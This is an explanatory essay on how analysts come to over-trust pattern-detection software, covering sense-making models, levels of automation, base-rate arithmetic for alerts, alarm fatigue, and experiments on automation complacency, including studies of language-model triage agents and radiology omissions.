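# Over-trust in automated pattern detection and its effects on analysts' work

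## What analysts do and what pattern detectors take over

An analyst's job is to find meaning in data and report a judgement about it. Intelligence officers, security staff who watch a company's network for intruders, and radiologists who read scans all do this. All of them now use *pattern detectors* for part of this work, which are any software that flags, ranks, matches or summarises data. An *alert* is a single item that a pattern detector puts forward for human attention.

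Analysts who share their work with pattern detection software can come to accept its findings with too little checking. Their jobs can also shrink or fill up with looking after the tool. How serious these problems become depends a good deal on which part of the work the software does.

### From data to report

Researchers call the core of an analyst's job *sense-making*, which means turning scattered data into an explanation that someone can test and report. According to the US National Academies, this step produces intelligence rather than raw information. Peter Pirolli and Stuart Card of the Palo Alto Research Center published the usual description of sense-making in 2005, and tool builders still use it. For example, *VisPile* (2025), a language-model system for reading large sets of intelligence documents, bases its design on their model.

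Pirolli (2006), in *Assisting People to Become Independent Learners in the Analysis of Intelligence*, divides the analyst's work into two loops. In the *foraging loop*, the analyst looks for information, filters it, reads it and extracts what matters. In the *sense-making loop*, she builds a mental model and adjusts it until it fits the evidence as closely as she can. She moves between the loops constantly, sometimes working from data to theory and sometimes returning from a theory to look for data.

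Suppose an analyst watches tankers for a government that enforces oil sanctions, and wants to know whether any of them are loading at sea from ships on the sanctions list. She gathers tracks from the transponders on large ships, which broadcast identity, position, course and speed, and adds satellite images, port records and whatever other agencies send her. She filters this material down to the tankers in one stretch of water over two months and puts the result in what analysts call a shoebox. *Human Functions, Machine Tools, and the Role of the Analyst* (Middleton, 2015) traces the name to the shoe boxes in which some analysts kept their index cards. The analyst then moves the items that bear directly on her question to a smaller evidence file.

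Then she spots a pattern. One tanker has dropped off the tracking map three times, for about nine hours each time, always near the same spot. She arranges the evidence in a *schema*, a structure for organising it. In this case, it is a timeline of the gaps in tracking, set against the positions of other ships. Now she needs hypotheses to explain the gaps. The crew may have switched the transponder off to hide a transfer of oil. The transponder may be faulty, or the receivers may cover that area badly. The captain may also be hiding the ship's position for fear of pirates.

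To test these she can use the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a method that Richards Heuer developed and Pirolli's team turned into software. She draws a grid of hypotheses against evidence and tries to rule hypotheses out instead of confirming the one she favours. The silence itself barely helps, because she would expect it under all four explanations. Neighbouring ships stayed on the map throughout, which counts against poor coverage. The tanker was riding high in the water when it went silent and low when it came back, which counts against a faulty transponder because it suggests the ship had loaded cargo. She still has to judge her confidence (moderate, say, since no image shows two ships side by side) and write the report, which someone in a ministry will use to decide whether to detain the tanker.

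In *The Sensemaking Process and Leverage Points for Analyst Technology*, a set of class slides on the 2005 paper, Rojo explains that analysts fit data into a schema, pick out the items that don't fit (the "residue"), and use them to build a better schema. This residue matters a lot once software enters the loop. If a program had discarded the tanker's low waterline at the filtering step, the analyst would have had no residue to examine and no particular reason to go back and look for it.

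Most intelligence work is less tidy than this. Pirolli's report reproduces a scale of problem types from a course at the Joint Military Intelligence College. The scale runs from questions an analyst can settle by looking something up, which depend almost entirely on facts and rarely lead to errors, to forecasts, such as what a navy will do in ten years, which depend almost entirely on judgement and have the highest chance of error. A chapter of the same report, drawing on interviews with ten analysts, also describes time pressure, heavy mental load and the difficulty of deciding which sources to believe in a field where deception is normal.

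Analysts in other fields follow the same steps, but the share of work each step takes varies. A network security analyst may spend most of a shift filtering. A scanner gathers the radiologist's data, leaving the radiologist to find patterns, form a hypothesis and write the report.

### Why agencies want the tools

No agency has the staff to do all this by hand. Dstl's *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), guidance from the British defence ministry's research laboratory, says that getting through everything available would take millions of analysts, and that even then human brains probably could not turn so much material into good answers. Middleton, who served in several US intelligence agencies, also expects there will never be nearly enough people to sort the data manually. In the ship case, tens of thousands of vessels broadcast at any moment, and one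 person can follow a few dozen.

*The Analytic Edge*, a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an analyst in 2020 whose data grow exponentially while her capacity to process them barely grows. CSIS argues that software would give her back time to think by ranking, summarising and sifting the data. It also hopes that software could correct for human bias by surfacing reports that an analyst loyal to a few trusted sources had missed or discounted. That hope is reasonable, because confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes, was a known problem in analysis long before anyone worried about over-trusting machines, and Pirolli's project set out to reduce it.

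### Kinds of pattern detector

The simplest pattern detector is a *threshold alarm*. Someone writes a rule, for example to send an alert whenever a tanker's transponder is silent for more than six hours. Anyone can read the rule and work out what it will miss, such as a silence of five hours and fifty minutes.

A *trained classifier* is built from examples and has no such rule for people to read. Its makers collect thousands of satellite images that people have labelled "tanker" or "fishing boat", and a training procedure adjusts the program until its outputs match the labels. The classifier then scores each new image, and its operator chooses the score above which an alert appears. Labelling is slow, and CSIS notes that analysts with the right clearance do most of it when the data is secret.

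An *anomaly detector* builds a statistical model of normal traffic and flags departures from it, so it needs no labelled examples of smuggling and can catch a method that nobody has seen before. It will also flag a tanker avoiding a storm, which is unusual but legal, and it may eventually treat a smuggler's unchanging weekly routine as normal.

A *language model*, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce text, can condense two hundred port reports into a paragraph. The paragraph makes claims and connections, and it looks much like something an analyst would write. From the paragraph alone, a reader can't tell which reports the model left out or whether any report supports a given sentence. The separate steps of the loop can also merge, as Li, Bonepalli and Mohanty (2026) observed with the older model GPT-4 in *What to Make Sense of in the Era of LLM?*

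An *agent* is a language model that runs repeatedly with access to tools. To answer an analyst's question, an agent can query the tracking database, pull images, use each result to choose the next query, and draft the report. The person may have very little to do. *Inkitiate* (2026) explores a workspace in which a user's handwritten marks start and steer agents that gather information, reason over selected material, and create or rearrange content.

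### How much of the work each one takes

In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens introduced the standard way to describe the division of labour between people and machines. They split a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. A machine can take over any stage to a low or high degree, independently of the others. For an analyst, the decision is usually the judgement that goes into the report, and carrying it out means sending the report or ordering new collection.

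For the degree of automation they used a ten-point scale, which fits decisions and actions best. At level 1 the machine gives no help. At level 4 it suggests one option, and at level 5 it carries that option out if the human approves. At level 6 the human has a limited time to veto. At level 7 the machine acts and then informs the human, and at level 10 it acts without any reference to the human at all. Applied to the pattern detectors in the ship case, the scheme comes out roughly like this:

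| Pattern detector | Stages it takes over | What the analyst still does |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold alarm | Acquisition, with a little analysis | Finds out why the tanker fell silent |
| Trained classifier | Analysis: names the object in the image | Works out what the tanker is doing there |
| Anomaly detector | Acquisition and analysis: picks out odd behaviour | Decides whether the oddity means anything |
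| Summarising language model | Analysis, often with a suggested judgement (level 4) | Checks the summary against the reports and sets the confidence |
| Agent | Potentially all four, at the level its owners allow | Approves the draft, vetoes it, or learns of it afterwards |

The degree of automation matters even at the first stage. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens point out that software that sorts or highlights incoming data leaves the raw data in view, whereas software that filters it may not. If a screen shows every tanker and marks the suspicious ones in red, an analyst can still notice an unmarked tanker behaving strangely, which she can't do if the screen shows only the marked ones.

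Middleton's account lists what people and tools did at each step of the process, which gives some idea of how far the boundary between them has moved since 2015. People defined the question, flagged what was relevant, chose the schema, reasoned about hypotheses and wrote the narrative. Tools mostly stored, organised and retrieved the results, although some were beginning to pick out items for priority review and surface hidden relationships between people. A language model can now draft a schema, a set of hypotheses and a narrative, all of which Middleton listed as human work.

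### Trusting the machine too much, or too little

In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) use *misuse* to mean over-reliance, which is accepting or depending on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. *Disuse* is neglecting a machine that would have helped, and false alarms commonly cause it. An example of disuse is an analyst who mutes the six-hour alarm because fishing boats trip it all day, and then misses the tanker.

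Both over-trust and under-trust in automation have caused problems outside the laboratory. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. They also cite paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the equipment's potential benefit.

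Over-reliance is defined in terms of accuracy, so relying heavily on a machine is not a fault in itself. If a classifier almost never mistakes a fishing boat for a tanker, and a check takes an hour, an analyst who skips most checks may be spending her time well. The aim is *appropriate reliance*, which means accepting the machine's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. This is difficult because she usually cannot tell whether the output is right without checking it.

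Over-reliance comes in two main forms. Researchers had mostly studied them separately until a review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), brought them together. *Automation complacency* is checking a machine too little because it has usually been right. Our analyst used to open the raw track behind every alert. After eight good months she opens one in twenty, and on a busy day none. This is complacency even if nothing has gone wrong yet. *Automation bias* is using the machine's output in place of one's own search and weighing of evidence. The analyst may be paying full attention, but once an alert labels the silence "probable oil transfer" she never draws up the other three hypotheses.

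Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA on computer aids for pilots and other operators, defines two kinds of mistake that result. An *omission error* is failing to notice a problem because the automated aid failed to detect it. For example, the tanker goes silent for five hours, the alarm is set for six, and the analyst, who would once have seen the gap on the map, does not look. A *commission error* is following a wrong machine output without verifying it against other available information, or despite information that contradicts it. Suppose an alert reports that the tanker met a sanctioned vessel on Tuesday, but a satellite image from the same hour shows one ship alone on open water. The analyst commits this error if she reports the meeting, whether she never opened the image or opened it and decided that the alert must be right.

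### Losing the role, or gaining a second one

These errors concern single judgements, but a wider worry is that software takes over the analyst's role. In the ship case, the anomaly detector selects the tanker, the language model generates the explanation, and an agent writes the text. The analyst's name is still on the report, but she has formed no hypothesis of her own and has no remaining evidence to test one against.

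People in the field also fear nearly the reverse, that analysts will keep their role and have to manage the machine as well. Someone has to set the thresholds, label the training images, check the summaries, correct the drafts, approve the agent's next step and document it all. This is *oversight work*, the work a person does because a machine does the task. Analysts working beside some AI systems told Dstl that they felt they were "baby-sitting a narrow-minded genius". Oversight work arises from what Parasuraman and Riley called *abuse* of automation, in which designers and managers automate functions without due regard for the effect on human performance, so that the operator's role becomes a by-product of the machine. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had argued much the same about industrial control rooms in 1983.

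An analyst may form fewer hypotheses about tankers than she did five years ago and still go home late because forty machine-written drafts needed her approval.

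## What an alert is worth when the thing sought is rare

Illegal oil transfers, break-ins on a well-run network and cancers in a screening clinic are all rare. This rarity often affects how many alerts turn out to be true more than the quality of the pattern detector does, which most people find surprising.

### The arithmetic

*Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that a detector flags. The *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless records that it flags by mistake, and the *base rate* is the share of all records that are true cases. An analyst looking at an alert mostly wants to know the *positive predictive value*, the share of alerts that are true:

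positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + false alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

Suppose an agency runs a detector over 1,000,000 vessel records, 100 of which show an illegal transfer of oil. The detector has a sensitivity of 95% and a false alarm rate of 1%. It flags 95 of the 100 transfers, but it also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless records, which adds 9,999 false alerts. The analyst therefore receives 10,094 alerts, of which only about 0.9% are correct (the positive predictive value). At five minutes per alert, reviewing them all takes about 841 hours, or roughly five months of full-time work.

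Suppose engineers cut the false alarm rate to 0.1% without losing any sensitivity. False alerts fall to about 1,000, the predictive value rises to about 8.7%, and the review takes 91 hours. This is a large improvement, but more than nine in ten alerts are still false.

Each detector misses five transfers. The analyst can't find them by working harder on her queue, because they are among the 990,000 or more records that raised no alert.

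People often confuse the false alarm rate with the share of alerts that are false. A product with a 1% false alarm rate can still give an analyst alerts that are 99% false if the thing it looks for is rare enough. Axelsson described this problem for intrusion detection more than two decades ago, according to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026).

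A detector's predictive value also changes when it is used on a different population. North American breast screening finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. At four per 1,000, a detector with 95% sensitivity and a 1% false alarm rate would have a predictive value of about 28%. On a laboratory test set where half the cases are cancers, its predictive value would be 99%.

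### Moving the threshold

An agency can quickly reduce false alarms by raising the score at which its existing detector sends an alert, but it will then miss more true cases. Reducing false alarms without that loss requires a better detector. The table shows the effect of raising this threshold for the first detector above. It assumes that the scores of true and harmless records follow two bell curves of equal width, which is a textbook simplification.

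| False alarm rate | Transfers flagged | Transfers missed | False alerts | Predictive value | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99 | 1 | 49,995 | 0.2% | 4,175 |
| 1% | 95 | 5 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 841 |
| 0.1% | 81 | 19 | 1,000 | 7.5% | 90 |
| 0.01% | 60 | 40 | 100 | 37.5% | 13 |

Going from 1% to 0.1% saves about 750 hours of analysts' time but misses 14 more transfers, which is about 54 hours saved for each additional miss. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed case does, and that can't be worked out from statistics. An agency tracking oil tankers might accept the trade-off, but a cancer clinic probably wouldn't.

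Human review involves a similar trade-off, because a reviewer who can dismiss false alerts can also dismiss true ones. In a simulation in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026), moving from minimal review to review of every alert cut the false alarm rate from 0.126 to 0.007. The detection rate also fell, from 0.971 to 0.885, because the simulated analysts recognised only 90% of the real attacks they looked at.

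Detectors seem to get narrower over time. When a security rule produces too many false alarms, someone usually adds an exclusion, which stops the rule from firing in a specific circumstance. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) followed nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of such rules. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times, and an estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force three years later. Exclusions lasted just as long when the rule was the only one covering a method of attack.

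Each exclusion may have been sensible when someone wrote it. One rule sends an alert when anyone deletes important scheduled tasks in Windows. Upgrades of Microsoft's antivirus software kept setting it off, so a maintainer exempted machine accounts. But Dhananjeyan and Kumaran found that, just by choosing the right filename, an attacker with no special privileges could satisfy 64.1% of the exclusions that name a file path. They studied the text of the rules and not live networks, so they can't say how many attacks went undetected this way.

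An alternative is to drop the fixed threshold and rank the alerts, so that the analyst works down the list until her time runs out. In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) tested this on eight sets of security alerts. Their scoring gives an alert more weight if, for example, its type is rare or several different rules have fired on the same machine within a short time. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen true alert ranks above a randomly chosen false one, which is 0.5 for random order. Ranking by the severity label on each rule averaged 0.72, and their combined score averaged 0.92.

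This is a real gain at almost no computing cost. Still, the analyst stops reading somewhere, and anything below that point goes unread.

### What security teams receive

Security operations centres, the teams that watch organisations' networks for intruders, rarely publish their data. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, draws on 115 million alerts from the team at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, covering 2018 to 2022. The team received an average of about 134,000 alerts a day until August 2020 and about 25,000 a day from December 2020.

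In the later period, only 0.01% of alerts related to successful attacks. Another 27% came from failed attempts, and 49% were *benign triggers*, where a rule correctly matches innocent activity, such as a security scan the centre had ordered. The researchers could not explain the remaining 24%. Similarly, the 21 practitioners in Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic's *99% False Positives* attributed most of their false positives to benign triggers. Better pattern matching won't remove these, because the rule has matched correctly and someone still has to know, for example, that the scan was authorised.

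Automatic blocking dealt with 45% of the Illinois alerts and left about 13,764 a day for a team of nine. If all nine spent an eight-hour day on nothing else, each alert would get about 19 seconds of one analyst's time.

Even 0.01% is too optimistic, because 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts behind that figure came from one break-in. In November 2021 an attacker entered a database server at 03:42 through an account with no password, without triggering an alert. The first alert came two minutes later, when the hijacked server began scanning other machines, and an analyst recognised the incident at 07:11. Of the eleven successful attacks in the four years, four raised no useful network alert, and the team learned of them from users or other sources. Yang and colleagues warn that they studied a single centre with an unusually open network and saw only its network alerts.

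In *SherAgent*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) worked with the security team of a large internet company, where hundreds of high-priority alerts a day still needed human review after filtering. Each alert took an analyst 10 to 20 minutes. At 15 minutes each, a hundred alerts take 25 hours of work.

Most figures for the share of alerts that nobody investigates come from surveys that vendors run or pay for, and they disagree. Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026* puts the average at 28%. A survey of 649 practitioners that another vendor commissioned, reported in BriefGlance's *AI Overload* (2026), implies 63%. These companies sell tools for reading alerts, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the Illinois workload makes it easy to believe that many alerts go unread.

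Language-model agents now review some alerts, and the base rate affects them too. The agent in *SIR-Bench* (2026) caught 97.1% of true alerts and rejected 73.4% of false ones. Its test set contained 475 true alerts out of 794, so about 84% of the alerts it passed on were true. If only one alert in 10,000 were true, as in Illinois, and the agent performed at the same rates, about one in 2,700 of the alerts it passed on would be true.

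### Crying wolf, and trusting the silence

Psychologists separately measure two ways people can respond to a detector like this. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, defines *compliance* as the tendency to act when an alert calls for action, and *reliance*, in a narrower sense of the word, as the tendency not to act when no alert appears.

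In Joachim Meyer's analysis, compliance should depend on the positive predictive value, and reliance on the chance that an unflagged record is harmless. For the first vessel detector, these are 0.9% and 99.9995%. An analyst who went only by these odds would dismiss every alert and never open an unflagged record. Either choice is defensible for any single record, but together they would miss all 100 transfers.

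The drop in compliance after many false alarms is called the *cry-wolf effect*. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, cite hospital research in which 85% to 99.4% of clinical alarms were invalid and staff became measurably slower to respond to real ones. They also describe a submarine's cybersecurity display on which some alerts never clear because they result from how the system was installed, so the sailor on watch learns to disregard the whole display. Something similar may have happened at the retailer Target, whose security team received alerts before its data breach and did not act on them.

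*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested whether false alarms and misses have separate effects on people. Thirty-two paid students used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while also watching a hard-to-read gauge. They pressed a key when the gauge left its safe range, which happened in half of the 80 trials. One group had no help. A second had a spoken alarm that was always right. A third had an alarm that caught all 40 failures but also went off in 32 of the 40 trials without one. The last group's alarm never went off falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The students knew which kind of mistake to expect.

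The alarm that missed failures had the effect Meyer predicted. Students watched the gauge themselves and caught about 95% of the failures the alarm missed, and when it did sound they responded in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as the group with the perfect alarm. Students with the false-alarm-prone alarm took 1.69 seconds to respond to a real failure, compared with 0.91 seconds for students with no alarm, and were also less accurate at telling failures from non-failures.

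More surprisingly, the students kept checking the gauge when the false-alarm-prone alarm was quiet, and their joystick work suffered. They could safely have ignored the gauge at those times, because this alarm never missed a failure. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, reports a similar effect from an earlier drone simulation with eye tracking, in which frequent false alarms drew pilots' eyes towards the raw readings. So false alarms seem to damage trust in the whole device, including when it is silent and correct. Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice a false alarm at once but may never discover a miss.

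The participants were small groups of students, and failures occurred in half the trials. An analyst can't check a million records that her detector didn't flag, however suspicious she has become. When the detector has usually been right not to flag records, people tend to stop checking them, as the research on complacency in the next section shows.

Software can also give too much weight to a search that finds nothing. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, gave language-model agents 1,247 security alerts, 225 of them from a staged attack, and let them search the surrounding records before closing or escalating each one. Depending on which of five common designs they used, the agents missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts. When their searches came back empty, four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of the attack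 alerts, although an empty result shows only that one particular query found nothing.

Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which a second agent challenges each proposed decision and a third requires stronger evidence before closing an alert. It missed 3.1% of attacks and sent 18.4% of alerts to people, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the other designs. The system did more than lower the threshold for escalation. Attacks made up 18% of the sample, so nearly all the alerts it escalated were real, and a design that escalates only 8.5% of alerts can't catch half of the attacks.

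### Rare targets are harder to see

Rarity also makes analysts less likely to recognise a true alert when they open it, whereas the arithmetic so far has assumed that they always do. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that in laboratory searches by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Researchers have since found this *low-prevalence effect* in airport screeners and drivers. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, it is very hard to reduce.

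Expertise offers only limited protection. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe mixed 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal workload of a hospital's radiologists. The radiologists knew about the experiment but not which scans belonged to it. They missed 30% of the cancers, compared with 12% when they read the same 100 cases in one sitting. Wolfe told WBUR (2011) that the important result is the gap between the two figures, and that the 30% should not count as a measure of the radiologists' ability.

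The effect also applies to particular kinds of target. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15%. An analyst who sees plenty of ordinary intrusions may still overlook an unusual one.

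Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. In some experiments, people caught their own misses when they could correct their last answer, so they may have pressed the key too quickly. In a study of 60 people, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared searches with targets in 10% and 50% of trials and attributed most of the misses to mind wandering.

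Only 95 of the 10,094 vessel alerts are true, just under 1%, so reviewing the queue is itself a search for rare targets. If the analyst missed 30% of the true alerts, as Wolfe's searchers did with targets at that prevalence, she would find about 66 of the 100 transfers, even though her detector flags 95. Nobody has shown that the laboratory figure applies to alert queues, and she may do better with good evidence in front of her. But the figure suggests that false alerts take time to read and also make the true ones harder to recognise.

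### Hazards outside the question

A language model can also leave out a hazard because its user asked about something else. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) compares this to inattentional blindness in people. In one study, 83% of radiologists searching a chest scan for lung nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla that experimenters had pasted into it.

Shin wrote 64 short radiology cases, each describing a lung nodule and a dangerous finding such as a collapsed lung under pressure. Four models received each case under three instructions: to report all clinically significant findings, to give a detailed work-up of the nodule, and, most strictly, to report only the nodule and mention nothing else. Two language models judged whether each answer mentioned the dangerous finding.

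All four models reported the danger almost every time under the open instruction and never under the strict one. When asked for a nodule work-up, GPT-4o reported it in 8% of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%.

The strict result is weak evidence of a fault, since the models followed their instructions. The work-up result is more worrying, because a busy doctor might well phrase a request that way and would certainly want to hear about a collapsed lung. The answers would also have looked fine to her. In a repeat of this test, the models completed the requested work-up in 91% of cases.

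Shin then ran 24 of the cases on three larger models. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the danger in at most 9% of cases under the two narrower instructions. GPT-5 never reported it, though many of its answers were empty and only 9 work-up cases were usable for comparison. Claude Opus 4.8 reported it in 83% to 96% of cases, including 96% when the instructions forbade any other finding or safety warning. So a model can avoid the omission, but its size doesn't predict well whether it will.

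The same thing happened with images. Shin pasted a yellow star or a faint disc onto chest images and asked the first four models to count the pairs of ribs. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini never mentioned the star, and the two Claude models mentioned it about half the time. When asked to describe everything in the image, the models reported it in 79% to 96% of images.

The cases were artificial and the judges were models too, so the percentages may not hold in a hospital. GPT-4o was also old by June 2026, when Shin ran the tests. Still, the same model reported the danger under one instruction and left it out under another, so lack of ability can't explain the difference.

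In a 24-case test, a second model that reread each case for omissions found every missing finding. On 24 cases with nothing to find, it raised three false alerts, a rate of about 12%, though none reported an emergency. At those rates, if 5 scans in 1,000 showed a danger the first model had left out, the second model would flag those 5 along with roughly 120 others, and a radiologist would have to read them all.

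## Why people stop checking a machine that is usually right

People learn to distrust a detector after false alarms and to trust it after a long run of correct results. Psychologists mostly attribute the tanker analyst's habit of opening only one track in twenty to limited attention rather than laziness. Someone with several jobs to do at once can't watch them all, so she shifts her attention from the one a machine seems to be handling to the ones that will go wrong without her. This is usually what her employer bought the machine to let her do.

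In the 1970s, air safety investigators were already using the word *complacency* for the failure to check a machine that is usually right. In August 1987 a Northwest Airlines jet crashed just after take-off from Detroit, killing 154 of the 155 people on board. The crew had not extended the flaps and slats, the parts of the wing that give extra lift at low speed. They had not used the checklist that would have caught the mistake, and the system that should have warned them wasn't working. *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction* (Prinzel, 2002), a NASA memorandum, attributes the crash partly to complacent reliance on the aircraft's automation.

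An early attempt to produce complacency in the laboratory failed. Prinzel describes a 1989 air traffic control simulation in which an automated aid broke down twice in two hours. Participants were slow to respond to the first breakdown but quicker to respond to the second. Raja Parasuraman and his colleagues suspected that the session was too short and that the participants, with only one task, had nothing to distract them.

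### The 1993 experiment

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, ran two experiments in which a total of 40 people used a flight simulation on a PC for four 30-minute sessions. The participants kept a drifting target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel in the aircraft's tanks. Meanwhile, the computer monitored a set of gauges and corrected the malfunctions it detected, and the participants had to catch any it missed.

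*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), a report to the US Navy, had described this design in more detail and given results from 24 adults. Sixteen malfunctions occurred every ten minutes. For half the participants, the computer either always caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions or always caught 9. For the other half, it switched between those two levels every ten minutes. When the computer caught a malfunction, a red light came on and the needle returned to normal within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice that the needle had shifted and press a key.

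The researchers warned everyone that the computer was not completely reliable and that they had to catch what it missed, but also told them to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel. A manager might similarly tell an analyst to concentrate on her report now that software analyzes the tracks.

Both groups spotted malfunctions well when they practised without the computer's help. In the first ten minutes with it, the difference between them was too small to rule out chance. In every later ten-minute block, the group whose computer varied in reliability did better. After the fourth block, that group was catching more than 80% of the computer's misses, while the group whose computer had constant reliability had a low detection rate throughout. The researchers switched off the computer's detection for the last 20 minutes. The constant-reliability group then improved but never caught up.

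When watching the gauges was their only task, people caught the failures very efficiently, whether the automation's reliability was constant or varied. This is the experiment's best evidence for the attention account. People stopped reading the gauges when they had something else to do, not because the gauges were especially hard to read or just because a computer was reading them too.

Some of the other results fit less well. People whose computer caught only 9 of 16 malfunctions did no better at catching the rest than people whose computer caught 14, so people neglected even a machine that missed almost half the faults. Parasuraman and colleagues found this somewhat surprising. They explained it with the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of *premature cognitive commitment*, which means forming a view of something on first meeting it and not reconsidering while it keeps behaving the same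 way. On this explanation, a change in reliability every ten minutes kept people from settling on a view. But later experiments linked higher reliability to more trust and poorer monitoring, so the level of reliability probably matters too, at least over a wider range than these two settings.

It is also unclear where the constant group's attention went. If they had moved it from the gauges to the joystick and the fuel, they should have done those tasks better than the varying group, but they didn't. Such an improvement did appear in a companion experiment in the same Navy report, where people tracked the target more accurately when the computer took over the gauges or the fuel, although the benefits of automation generally shrank with practice. The measures in the reliability experiment may have been too coarse to detect a small gain, or the varying group may have looked at the gauges no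 more often than the constant group but at better moments.

Prinzel describes a 1997 replication that moved the gauges to the centre of the screen, in plain view. People with a constantly reliable computer still missed many of its failures.

### A loop that good results strengthen

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the 2010 review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, combines findings like these into a single model. In this model, a person's inclination to rely on a machine depends on the machine, such as how reliable and consistent it is and how much of the task it does; on the situation, mainly how many other tasks need attention; and on the person, such as her general attitude to automation. Together, these factors shift her attention away from the raw data. She may not look at the data at all, or may look without taking in what contradicts the machine.

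If an analyst skips a check and the machine was right, nothing bad happens, she saves some time, and she becomes slightly more inclined to skip the next one. If the machine was wrong, she may make an omission or commission error. She becomes more watchful again if she notices the machine's failure, but a failure she doesn't notice feels just like a success. Since a good machine is nearly always right, most of her experience encourages her to check less.

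The review found complacency in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. It also found automation bias in experts and in teams, and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it. Under the model, a plausible reason instructions have little effect is that being told to check does not reduce the analyst's other tasks, and each correct output makes checking seem less necessary. Participants in the gauge experiment were explicitly warned that the computer would miss malfunctions, but half of them still watched it poorly.

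Confidence in one's ability to monitor seems to help, but it also has drawbacks. In Prinzel's study, greater confidence reduced the potential for complacency, but it also narrowed the ways people managed their workload and made other hazardous mental states more likely.

Ordinary learning may be enough to produce much of this complacency. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a computer model of human performance in which simple linked units learn by adjusting the strength of their links. The model reproduced the basic complacency effect, the benefit of varying reliability, and the effects of task complexity and of handing control back to the person from time to time. So people could develop a habit of not responding because not responding keeps turning out fine, even if they aren't overconfident and have no particular opinion about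 the machine.

### When checking less is the right choice

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 to the idea of complacency. "To claim that behaviour is complacent is to blame the operator", they wrote, in a passage quoted in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance. They thought the fault might lie in the design of the system. The Detroit crash and the gauge experiment both give this view some support. The pilots' warning system was not working when they needed it, and the experiment's green light kept showing "OK" during every malfunction the computer missed.

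A source that is rarely wrong needs fewer checks than one that is often wrong. Anyone who doesn't check constantly will miss some failures, even on the best possible schedule, so a missed failure doesn't show that someone was complacent. To show that, a critic has to work out how often the person should have checked and then show that they checked less often than that.

The correct rate follows from comparing two costs. If the analyst accepts an output without checking it, her expected loss is the chance of an error multiplied by the damage an error does. If she checks, she pays for the check and still suffers from the errors that it fails to catch. Subtracting one from the other gives the rule that she should check when

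(chance of error) × (chance of catching it) × (loss) > cost of checking

Suppose the machine is wrong once in 200 outputs, and a check takes two minutes and catches half of the errors. An uncaught error takes the analyst 100 minutes to fix. On average, each two-minute check saves her 1/200 × 1/2 × 100 = 0.25 minutes, or 15 seconds, so she should not check.

Now suppose that the same error takes up 10,000 minutes of her organisation's time, because a ministry detains the wrong tanker and several departments spend weeks sorting it out. Each check now saves 1/200 × 1/2 × 10,000 = 25 minutes on average, so she should check every output. With these figures, checking saves more time than it takes once an error takes up more than 800 minutes.

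Each answer is correct for the person whose losses it counts. An analyst who skips the check may be fully alert and reasoning well about what she herself stands to lose, though her manager will probably still call it complacency. If she is already alert, telling her to be more attentive won't do much good.

The rule assumes, for simplicity, that a check never leads her to reject a correct output and that two minutes are equally valuable on any day. In practice, checking takes time from her other work, so she gives up more by checking when she is busy. This makes the central result of the 1993 experiment harder to interpret. People stopped watching the gauges only when they had other tasks, and a rational person following the rule would also watch them less then.

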